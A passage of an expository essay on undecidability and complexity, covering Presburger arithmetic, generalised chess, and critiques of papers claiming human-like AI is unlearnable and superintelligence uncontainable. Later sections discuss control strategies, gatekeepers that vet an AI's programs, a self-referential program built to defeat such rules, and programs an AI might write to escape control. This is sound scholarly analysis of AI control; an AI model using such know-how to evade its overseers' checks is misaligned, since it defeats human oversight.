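In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, published an algorithm that determines whether any given first-order statement about addition of natural numbers is true. The problem becomes undecidable if statements can also use multiplication.

The algorithm removes the variables one at a time. Take the statement "there is an x, divisible by 3, with a < x < b". Among any three consecutive numbers one is divisible by 3, so if such an x exists, one of a+1, a+2 and a+3 will do. The statement is therefore equivalent to:

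```
(a+1 < b and 3 divides a+1)  or
(a+2 < b and 3 divides a+2)  or
(a+3 < b and 3 divides a+3)
```

The variable x is gone, but the statement is three times as long. Repeating this for every variable leaves only claims about particular numbers, such as "5 < 7", which are easy to check. However, each removal can multiply the length again and bring in larger divisors. D. C. Cooper found a more efficient version of the method, and in 1978 Derek Oppen proved that it runs in at most triply exponential time, meaning time bounded by 2^(2^(2^(cn))) for statements of length n and some constant c.

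Some of this running time is unavoidable. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm that decides Presburger arithmetic takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on at least one statement of each sufficiently large length n. If c were 1, the bound would be about 4 billion steps at n = 5, 10^19 at n = 6 and 10^38 at n = 7, because each extra symbol squares it. If c were 1/10, it would take ten extra symbols to square the bound.

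The proof constructs a short formula that uses only addition but correctly expresses "x times y equals z" for all x up to an enormous limit. With this formula, a statement can describe a Turing machine's run for a doubly exponential number of steps. For any given algorithm, a diagonal argument then produces a statement that the algorithm takes a long time to decide.

As with the halting problem, the slow statement depends on the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't identify one statement that is slow for every algorithm.

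Fischer and Rabin's lower bound also applies to the length of proofs in any complete system whose axioms are easy to recognise. Some true statements about addition therefore have proofs, but even the shortest is too long to write down. By contrast, if ZF is consistent, it contains no proof, of any length, that the Turing machine Z runs for ever.

Programmers nevertheless use algorithms for Presburger arithmetic all the time. A program that reads the entry at position i + 1 of a list of length n must never read past the end. If it does so only when i + 1 < n, and positions are numbered from 0, the condition to check is simple:

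```
for every i and n, if i + 1 < n, then i + 1 is at most n - 1
```

Program verifiers generate thousands of conditions like this one, and most take a fraction of a second to check. According to Reddy and Loveland's *Presburger Arithmetic with Bounded Quantifier Alternation*, Cooper applied his procedure in a program verifier, and others then concentrated on the restricted parts of the theory that verification needs. Isabelle, Coq and Lean, the proof assistants behind the seL4 and Busy Beaver proofs, all include procedures for parts of the theory.

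These conditions are easier partly because they do not keep switching between "for every" and "there is". The hardest statements have the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z there is a w", with more switches as they get longer. Fürer (1982), in *The complexity of presburger arithmetic with bounded quantifier alternation depth*, proved that limiting the number of switches lowers the complexity by one exponential. Some cases are still very slow, but the conditions that come from programs are usually short and rarely resemble them.

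### Chess and checkers

Generalised chess extends the game to boards of n by n squares, with more pieces on larger boards. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position on a board of any size. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that this problem is complete for exponential time, meaning that some algorithm solves it in exponential time and every other problem solvable in exponential time translates quickly into it. One such problem is whether a program halts within a given number of steps, so a fast algorithm for generalised chess would give a fast version of `quick_halts`, which the diagonal argument rules out. Unlike most results about infeasibility, this one does not depend on any unproven assumption. The proof leaves out the rule that allows a player to claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

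The theorem describes how the time grows as the board grows, so it doesn't apply to chess on an 8-by-8 board. That game has finitely many positions, and a finite table could list the best move in each. *Solving chess* explains that, by Zermelo's theorem, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. So if one program always prints "White wins", another "Black wins" and a third "draw", one of them is right about the opening position, but nobody knows which.

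*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) describes the 1981 result as being about "standard Chess". Taken literally, this is false, because no game on a board of fixed size can be complete for exponential time. "Standard" probably refers to the usual aim of the game, as opposed to that of a selfmate, in which White tries to force Black to checkmate White.

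Fraenkel (2006) questioned the view of some experts that ordinary chess is difficult because of its huge number of possible moves. He pointed out that nim, at moderate sizes, has more moves than chess and still has a very easy winning strategy. In nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning player writes the heap sizes in binary and always leaves an even number of 1s in each column. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, which have two 1s in every column, so the player who must move from there loses against correct play.

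Fraenkel then considered whether chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody has noticed. He argued that this is "rather unlikely", partly because of the theorem about n-by-n boards. The theorem rules out an easy strategy that works on every board, but not one that exploits some peculiarity of the 8-by-8 board, so Fraenkel was right to treat the theorem only as a reason for doubt.

Generalised checkers (draughts in Britain) is also complete for exponential time. Yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved the ordinary game on an 8-by-8 board, which is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. They worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion, and then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. Checkers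 has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the forward search had to examine only about 10^14. A proof that a player can hold the draw must consider every move the opponent might make but only one good reply to each.

The theorem about generalised checkers did not prevent ordinary checkers from being solved. Chess remains unsolved simply because it has about 10^44 or 10^45 positions, some 10^24 times as many as checkers. But endgame tables give the correct result for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer.

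### An undecidable problem that is easy almost everywhere

An undecidable problem can also be solvable on most inputs, even though no algorithm solves every case. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov 2013, first published in 2006) proves that, in one common model, an algorithm correctly settles the halting question for almost all Turing machines. The machines have n states and a separate halt state, and they start on a tape that is filled with 0s and infinite only to the right. The head begins on the leftmost square. If it tries to move left from there, it falls off the tape and the run ends, which does not count as halting.

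Here, "almost all" means that the proportion of n-state machines the algorithm settles approaches 100 per cent as n increases. This proportion is well defined because there are finitely many n-state machines for each n.

The algorithm runs a machine with n states for at most n steps. If the machine halts or its head falls off the tape before any state repeats, the algorithm gives the answer. Otherwise it returns "unknown". This takes polynomial time, meaning the running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length.

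This works because the head of a randomly chosen machine at first moves left or right with equal probability. When the machine enters a state for the first time, its steps so far have not depended on its rules for that state, so among all the machines that agree up to this point, exactly half go left next and half go right. If the number of states n is very large, a machine is unlikely to return to an earlier state in its first thousand steps, say, so its head wanders at random for that long. A random walk that starts at the left edge eventually falls off it with probability 1, as George Pólya proved in 1921. Half of these walks fall off at the first step and five-eighths by the third, but about 8 per cent are still on the tape after 100 steps, and about 1 per cent after 6,400. "Almost all" therefore means at least 99 per cent only when n is very large.

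The algorithm succeeds because the typical machine in this model falls off the tape before it has done anything interesting. The proportion of machines that halt approaches zero, but Hamkins and Miasnikov note that it would approach 100 per cent if falling off the tape counted as halting.

The proof fails for tapes that are infinite in both directions, as in the Busy Beaver game, because there is no edge to fall off. The paper leaves open whether the theorem holds for them and calls the theorem's sensitivity to the model "unsatisfactory". It proves a weaker result for every kind of tape. A machine with n states has 2n rules, and a rule chosen at random leads to the halt state with probability 1/(n + 1). The probability that no rule does so is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e², about 13.5 per cent. Machines with no such rule never halt, and an algorithm can recognise them by reading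 their tables.

The proportion of instances an algorithm can solve also depends on how the instances are numbered. If the number 2^n stands for the nth halting question and the answer for every other number is "no", an algorithm can correctly answer "no" for every number that isn't a power of two, which covers all but a vanishing share of the whole numbers. But an algorithm that decided the entire problem would also decide the halting problem. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls such a problem "almost decidable". Similarly, Hamkins and Miasnikov observe that if every string of characters counted as a program, nearly all programs would contain errors and do nothing. A language model's low rate of wrong answers needs to be interpreted with similar care.

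Whether a problem is decidable and whether its usual instances are easy are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Usual instances are easy | Usual instances are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | Is this whole number prime? | Can White force a win from this position in generalised chess? |
| Undecidable | Does this randomly chosen machine with a one-way tape halt? | Does this polynomial equation have a solution in whole numbers? |

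The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 belongs in the last cell. It has a solution if negative numbers are allowed, but nobody found one until 2019, and each number in it has 17 digits. Presburger arithmetic has a higher proven lower bound than generalised chess, but it belongs in the first cell for the conditions that come from verifying programs.

### A claimed proof that learning human-like AI is infeasible

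Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use complexity theory to argue, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable in this sense if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each a pair consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of n bits, and each has a set of behaviours that count as human. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is:

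```
Given:  a way of sampling from D, and a size limit K
Find:   a program A, of size at most K, that picks a human behaviour
        more often than random choice would, by a margin ε(n)
```

The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With situations of 1,000 bits and two possible behaviours, one of them human, being right 50.1 per cent of the time could be enough. Dr. Ingenia's probability of success only has to stay above a similar bound. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program is certain to exist. The paper makes these assumptions so that her task is easier than that of real engineers, and argues that if even her task is intractable, theirs must be too.

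The proof starts from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, the task is to decide whether some small, fast program always predicts y from x or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for a very large class of problems, including many puzzles and scheduling tasks.

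Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. We could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the program it produces on new samples. If a perfect predictor exists, the method should find a program that beats chance, at least after several attempts. If none exists, no program can. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so AI-by-Learning must be at least as hard.

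The paper describes its result as proof that the task is infeasible. This is slightly too strong even for AI-by-Learning as defined, because the result assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The lower bounds for Presburger arithmetic and generalised chess need no such assumption.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable, and that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind and will be at best a "decoy". They also rule out building a mind from separately learned parts, because a tractable way of assembling the parts would contradict the theorem.

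The conclusion requires a further step, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies as the flaw. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method that learns from human data need not learn anything from the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof does not rule it out. The two claims are:

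```
for every fast learning method there is a distribution it fails to learn   (the theorem)
every fast learning method fails to learn the human distribution           (the conclusion)
```

This is the same mistake as concluding from the theorem about n-by-n boards that ordinary chess is infeasible. Guerzhoy compares it to calling one logical formula hard because the general problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true is NP-complete. Some formulas have a structure that makes them easy.

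Guerzhoy supports the objection by changing the subject of the proof. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled images, and conclude that learning to label them is intractable. Neural networks learned to do this in 2012. ImageNet is a single collection of images of limited size, whereas the theorem is about growing n, but his other example doesn't have this limitation. Learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale is easy for images of any size, and the proof would apply to it too.

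Van Rooij and colleagues write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". That would not matter in many hardness proofs. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, for example, began with arbitrary computations unrelated to chess and translated them into positions on a chessboard. The 2024 proof, by contrast, translates Perfect-vs-Chance into samples that nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour. The idealised conditions therefore do not guarantee that Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. She has perfect data, but her method must also cope with distributions that no real engineer would meet.

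One way to repair the argument would be to show that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, and van Rooij and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that human cognition can in principle compute anything a Turing machine can. If people carried out an encryption method by hand, no learner could predict the results without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people may not be able to execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps can become training data, and the task may become easier. If the key is deliberately left out of the data, the failure to learn is neither surprising nor interesting, so a repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable behaviour matters.

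It would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and it would have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. A method that fails on most distributions can do well on the kind it favours. For example, the neural networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Children learn human behaviour from limited experience, so at least one kind of learner has a suitable bias, though evolution had a very long time to produce it.

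Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-like AI inevitable, a point that does not depend on their theorem. He does not claim that such AI can be learned in a reasonable time.

Van Rooij has since stated the conclusion more strongly. The 2024 paper describes AI systems made "in the short-run" as decoys, but in June 2026 she said that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition", however many resources companies use. She said this in a Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. The release announces *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in which she and Olivia Guest warn psychologists against treating such systems as minds. Van Rooij refers to their earlier research for the claim about training, and the release does not mention Guerzhoy's objection.

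## The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided proposals for controlling one into those that limit what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet, and those that give it goals that match human interests. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued from Turing's theorem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that containment is impossible in principle. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published a revised version under the same title in 2021, which received wide press coverage.

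The paper's theorem is correct, but it is about all programs, while the conclusion is about one AI system. Guerzhoy found a similar gap in the proof that human-like AI is infeasible to learn. The gap is harder to see in the containment argument because a single program can run every other program.

### The proof

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and therefore any other program. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that running R on D will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. They divide the strategy into two programs:

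```
harm(R, D):
    if running R on D harms humans: return true
    else: return false

control(R, D):
    if harm(R, D): block the run
    else: allow the run
```

To prove that `harm` cannot exist, they use a third program:

```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

`harm_humans` is an explicit operation that does harm and then finishes. The first line harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world. `halt_harm` therefore harms humans exactly if T halts on I. If `harm` were always right, `harm(halt_harm, (T, I))` would decide whether T halts on I for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the harming problem is undecidable (the paper's Theorem 1).

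The proof would work with any other operation in place of `harm_humans`. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever prints a full stop.

The paper needs Assumption 2 to get from harm to containment. Because R and D are "arbitrarily complex", the paper assumes that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D can be any input to such a machine, and that R's language contains at least one operation like `harm_humans`. Corollary 3 then states that the containment problem is incomputable.

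### The paper and its press release

The journal version is worded more carefully than the preprint. Its abstract calls "total containment" impossible, while the preprint's abstract says only "containment". The journal version also adds a note that Turing's theorem "does not assert that no program can be predicted to halt". After Corollary 3, it adds that "no single algorithm" can handle "an arbitrary instance" of the problem, and compares this with checking software, where people make progress by accepting approximate solutions.

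Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app cannot set off a nuclear war, yet people are confident that they are "not in one of the troublesome cases". The researchers consider it "not obvious" that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and concede that nobody can answer this question using computability theory.

Little of this caution reached the public. Two of the paper's authors worked at a Max Planck institute, and the Max Planck Society announced in a press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". The release includes the words "no single algorithm" but leaves out "arbitrary instance", which turns a statement about all programs into one about whichever AI the reader has in mind.

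In the same release, Iyad Rahwan, one of the two, explains that a containment algorithm might never finish, and people would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI. That would make the algorithm "unusable". But `control` lets the AI run only after `harm` returns "false", so the AI does nothing while the analysis continues. This failure makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous.

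Fourmilab's blog post *Does Computability Theory Exclude Containment of Superintelligence?* (2021) summarised the preprint as arguing that limits to computability make "all proposed strategies" for containment impossible, but some strategies don't involve predicting anything. Someone can seal a computer off from the world without knowing what it will compute, and the proof of Theorem 1 itself assumes that an isolated machine is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues instead object that isolation would forgo most of the benefits of a superintelligence.

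Later papers have repeated the argument or made similar ones. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* accepts it as proof that perfect containment is impossible, and recommends managing risks instead. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues' *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. But the ability to run every program does not make a machine unpredictable. An ordinary laptop can do this, apart from its limited memory, and people can predict what it will do when it runs a calculator program.

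Some of the supporting material in the 2021 version is also inaccurate or out of date. The paper states that Rice's theorem covers "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, but the theorem covers only properties determined by a machine's inputs and outputs. The paper gives "display superintelligence" as an example of an undecidable property and infers that people may not notice when superintelligent machines arrive. If intelligence depends partly on speed, the theorem does not apply to it, because a fast program and a slow one can give the same outputs. In any case, people could recognise a particular superintelligent machine from its achievements without an algorithm that classifies all machines.

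To show how difficult containment would be in practice, the paper mentions about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had managed to prove run forever. The S(5) proof has since settled all of them. The paper correctly concludes from the Busy Beaver game that the problem may be solvable for any given number of states, although the methods must become more complex as the number grows. It then suggests that recognising a harmful superintelligence is harder "from a computability point of view" than recognising a busy beaver. This is wrong if harm is defined as an explicit operation, because an algorithm for either problem would yield an algorithm for the halting problem, which would in turn solve both.

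### From all programs to one AI

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. According to the reply, the theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but "we are interested in studying particular programs". For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. Similarly, no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

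This reply is not enough by itself, because the proof of Theorem 1 needs just one program, `halt_harm`, and varies only its input (T, I). No algorithm can determine, for every input, whether this program does harm.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove the same thing for a model of current AI agents. In their model, an agent repeatedly asks a computer to run a program and adds the result to the text it works from. One simple agent asks the computer to run a program p on the user's input x and, if p finishes, asks it to run a dangerous program q. If p is a universal program, no algorithm can determine for every x whether the agent will ask to run q. Nor can any algorithm list exactly the inputs on which the agent is safe.

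For any single input, however, there is a program that prints the right answer, as there is for any single question. Franco and Gershenson note that for any chosen length, there is also a table of the right answers for all inputs up to that length, though no algorithm can produce this table for every length.

Someone deciding whether to release an AI system mainly wants to know whether any input would make it do harm, which is a single question for each system. For `halt_harm` the answer is yes, because it does harm when T is a program that stops immediately, and that is enough to decide against releasing it without a theorem. If a system is harmless on every input, an algorithm that always answers "harmless" is right every time. Deciding which inputs make a system do harm can therefore be undecidable only if some inputs do, and in fact only if infinitely many do.

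It may still be hard to prove that a safe system is safe. Suppose a program runs the Turing machine Z, which searches for a contradiction in standard set theory (ZF) and halts only if it finds one, and then calls `harm_humans`. If ZF is consistent, the program is safe, but ZF cannot prove that the program is safe. An engineer could avoid this problem by not putting a dangerous operation after such a search.

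Assumption 2 describes a system that can execute any program as a subroutine. In its second reply, CSER argues that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not do this. It adds that a superintelligence would have no obvious reason to run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

In fact, the corollary does not follow for every machine that satisfies Assumption 2. Consider this one:

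```
simulate(T, I):
    run T on I
    store the result
```

A universal interpreter can simulate every program, but even if it is written in a language that includes `harm_humans`, it never calls that operation. The paper also assumes that running T on I is harmless. Whether `halt_harm` causes harm is undecidable because it calls `harm_humans` only if an arbitrary computation halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification cannot help with superintelligent machines, because these are "written in Turing-complete programming languages", which can express any computation. But such languages can also express simple programs. The programmers of the seL4 kernel wrote it in C, which is Turing-complete apart from memory limits, and still proved it correct.

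CSER does not claim that advanced AI will be easy to predict in practice, and calls its potential for unintended consequences a great source of risk. Its second reply describes a choice that developers have largely not made. Franco and Gershenson note that agents now write and run code, browse the web and send messages, mostly without direct supervision. Such an agent comes much closer to satisfying Assumption 2 than a system that can only answer questions. People can still limit what an agent's programs have access to, even though nobody can predict every program it might run.

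### A controller that blocks too much

The paper's definition of containment requires the controller to allow every harmless run, so Theorem 1 does not rule out a controller that blocks every harmful run and some harmless ones. In the extreme case, the controller blocks everything, which is safe but useless. A better controller blocks only the runs it cannot prove harmless.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) models such a controller as a gatekeeper that checks programs submitted by an AI assistant and must block any that would perform a forbidden operation, described as opening a safe. Every rule for admitting or rejecting a program must rely on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Running a program until it opens the safe provides evidence of a violation. But no set of rules can clear all the programs that never open it, because the rules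 could then also confirm, for every program that never halts, that it runs forever, which is impossible.

So if the rules never admit a dangerous program, they must also fail to admit some safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs an example:

```
contrary_plan():
    search for evidence that the rules would accept
        as clearing contrary_plan
    if the search succeeds: open the safe
```

For any gatekeeper's rules, someone can write a program that searches for its own clearance under those rules and opens the safe if it finds it. The program is only slightly longer than the rules. If the rules cleared it, they would have admitted a dangerous program, so rules that admit only harmless programs never clear it. The program then searches forever and does no harm, but the gatekeeper can't admit it. Refusing it loses nothing, since it does nothing useful.

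Pérez-Acle concludes that a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and does not have to classify every program. A verifier in the Linux operating system similarly admits small extensions to the kernel only if it can prove them safe. How many safe programs a gatekeeper refuses depends on its rules. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule, "admit a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it", on every model of a certain kind with three, four and five states. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

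In the model that Alfonseca and colleagues use, harm is a labelled operation, so a controller could prevent it without any prediction. The controller could run R and intercept `harm_humans` just before it takes effect, leaving all harmless runs undisturbed. This does not meet the paper's definition, which requires a decision before the run, but it would achieve what people want from containment.

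In the real world, actions are not labeled as harmful or harmless. Whether sending a particular email does harm may depend on who reads it and what they do next. This is a serious obstacle to containing a superintelligence, but it is separate from the one in the theorem, which assumes an exact definition of harm.

Blocking also does not help when the AI has a duty to act. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. Checkable evidence cannot confirm every case of compliance, because infinitely many requests may follow the ones already answered. It cannot confirm every violation either, because an unanswered request may still be answered later. A controller that blocks every program it cannot clear will then break the rule itself by leaving requests unanswered.

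### Harm within a limited time

Whether R does harm on D within N steps is decidable, because an algorithm can run R on D in isolation for N steps. This may be infeasible, because if D really is the state of the world, the simulation needs a model of everything relevant to R's behaviour. Even for programs that need no such model, no method that is always right can be much faster than running them.

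Pérez-Acle applies the argument against `quick_halts` to gatekeepers, showing that for any gatekeeper that is always correct, someone can write a program that the gatekeeper needs about the whole time limit to judge. By similar reasoning, a gatekeeper needs more memory than the programs it judges. Franco and Gershenson report that predicting the safety of agents with limited context and running time is decidable, but among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a modest amount of memory.

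Experiments suggest that such cases are rare among randomly chosen programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, with 4 to 24 instructions each, and found that 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps detected every unsafe program with four instructions, but missed 30.2 per cent of those with 24. Running each for 128 steps missed none. When Pérez-Acle wrote programs specifically to defeat a gatekeeper, every gatekeeper that stopped running them early or only read their code was wrong every time.

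A program that a superintelligence wrote to escape control would resemble these deliberate cases more than the random ones. Such a program can defeat a gatekeeper that always answers quickly, but it cannot get past one that admits only programs it can prove safe, as long as the gatekeeper's proofs are sound and its rules cover the kind of harm in question.

Theorem 1 rules out a universal inspector that takes any AI system and any input and always determines correctly whether harm will follow. Any real inspector must sometimes be wrong or fail to reach a verdict. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the best case as an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But an inspector can be cautious enough to err only by rejecting harmless systems, so that it never approves a harmful one. The theorem also doesn't determine how well people could inspect one particular superintelligence that they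 had designed for inspection.

### Building AI from parts that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to design AI systems so that people can verify them. It was published in Scientific Reports, after a 2024 preprint titled *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Melo and colleagues assume that there is already a "judge", a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They therefore propose starting with a few components that have been proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that preserve this property, so that the design itself provides the guarantee.

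Melo and colleagues use neural networks as their main example. A typical network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks. If the input has L bits, an algorithm can check all 2^L possible inputs against the judge. This settles the question but takes too long unless the input is tiny. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as a practical limit, which would take a million computers about 38 years at a billion steps per second each.

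A less demanding method is to filter the outputs. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it and replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts. The combined system always satisfies the judge, though it may be less useful. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 1, because the filter changes the system's behaviour without having to predict it.

Loops can undo the guarantee that a system will halt. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it generates an end marker, which it might never do, so developers limit the length of the text. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

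They go too far in claiming that making halting decidable also makes other properties decidable. The program `watch`, from the discussion of Rice's theorem, always halts, but no algorithm can determine for every version of it whether that version ever returns 0. If the judge rejects only the output 0, alignment is undecidable even for these programs. Checking every input of a neural network works because the network always halts and its inputs have a fixed length.

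Halting is also unusually easy to preserve when combining parts, whereas Franco and Gershenson find that individually safe agents may behave unsafely together. Besides halting, the preprint's worked examples include keeping a number between 0 and 1, which is far simpler than avoiding harm. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable without achieving it, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. Their proposal resembles the seL4 group's approach of designing a system with its proof in mind.

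### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite hardware

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite machines that halt does not remove the impossibility. The argument relies partly on a theorem the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

The theorem is about finite structures. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, such as points joined by arrows. A sentence of first-order logic, which uses phrases like "for every point" and "there is a point", may be true in some structures and false in others. Here is one:

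```
if every point has exactly one arrow leaving it,
and no two arrows lead to the same point,
then every point has an arrow leading to it
```

If every point in a finite structure has one arrow leaving it, and no two arrows lead to the same point, then every point has an arrow leading to it, because n arrows that lead to n different points must reach all n. This is false in the infinite structure of the whole numbers with an arrow from each number to the next, since no arrow leads to 0.

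Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures. For any Turing machine M, one can write a sentence stating that a run of M starts correctly, that each moment follows from the last by M's rules, and that M eventually reaches its halting state. The objects are moments and squares of tape, and the relations give the machine's state, the position of its head and the symbol on each square at each moment. This sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if M halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures if and only if M runs forever. An algorithm that confirmed all such negations would confirm every case in which a machine runs forever, which is impossible.

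Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. As Gumbau Mezquita states in a corollary, this result does not apply to one given machine, because an algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is true in one fixed finite structure by checking every case. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a useful guarantee must still cover every configuration, since an AI that modifies itself may end up on any of them.

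But Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't show that such a guarantee is impossible for a particular AI. The theorem rules out an algorithm that handles every sentence, while a developer needs to know only whether one system meets one safety requirement on hardware of every size. The sentence about arrows covers infinitely many finite structures, and a one-line argument proves it for all of them. If the developer also limits the size of the hardware, only finitely many configurations remain, and the problem is decidable.

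Checking them all may still be infeasible, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that even a single finite structure can be too hard to check in the worst case. The paper uses chess on an 8-by-8 board as its example, claiming that finding an efficient algorithm for it is equivalent to settling a famous open problem about computing time and memory. Like the other claims about ordinary chess, this one applies a result about boards of every size to a board of one size.

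The paper's second main theorem is about AI systems that modify themselves. It assumes that a fixed rule turns each program into its successor and makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that people can certify a system as permanently safe only if its behaviour eventually stops changing.

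That inference fails for a simple example. Suppose that a program is safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 5, and that each new version adds 1 to every answer of the previous version. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, such as one that always answers 4, and it meets the theorem's other conditions. Now start with a program that takes a whole number and adds 10. The next version adds 11, the one after that adds 12, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, but no version gives an answer below 10, so all of them are safe. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but one line of arithmetic is enough to show that this one stays safe.

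Gumbau Mezquita also considers verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. For any such set of inputs, some system behaves well on all of them and badly on another, so these verifiers cannot be certain. This is a sound objection to relying on tests alone. Gumbau Mezquita then claims that every verifier that finishes has this limit, but a verifier can also read the program and so cover every input, as in the one-line proof about `double`.

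The same distinction matters for the paper's argument that one AI cannot reliably supervise another. According to Gumbau Mezquita, an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. If the supervised system has to supply a proof, a proof checker can end this regress, because the checker does not have to be as general as the system. Gumbau Mezquita lists this arrangement among the practical options, but notes that it would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. In the Busy Beaver project, the proof assistant Rocq already checks proofs by language models that can do far more than it can.

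## The claim that language models must always hallucinate

Rocq rejects a language model's invalid proofs, but no comparable checker exists for most of what language models write. Language models sometimes give fluent, confident, false answers, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

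Since 2024, several papers have argued from the theorems of Turing and Gödel that language models will always hallucinate, however much they improve. The arguments depend on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) defines it as an incorrect "yes" or "no" to a yes-or-no question, so "I don't know" is not a hallucination.

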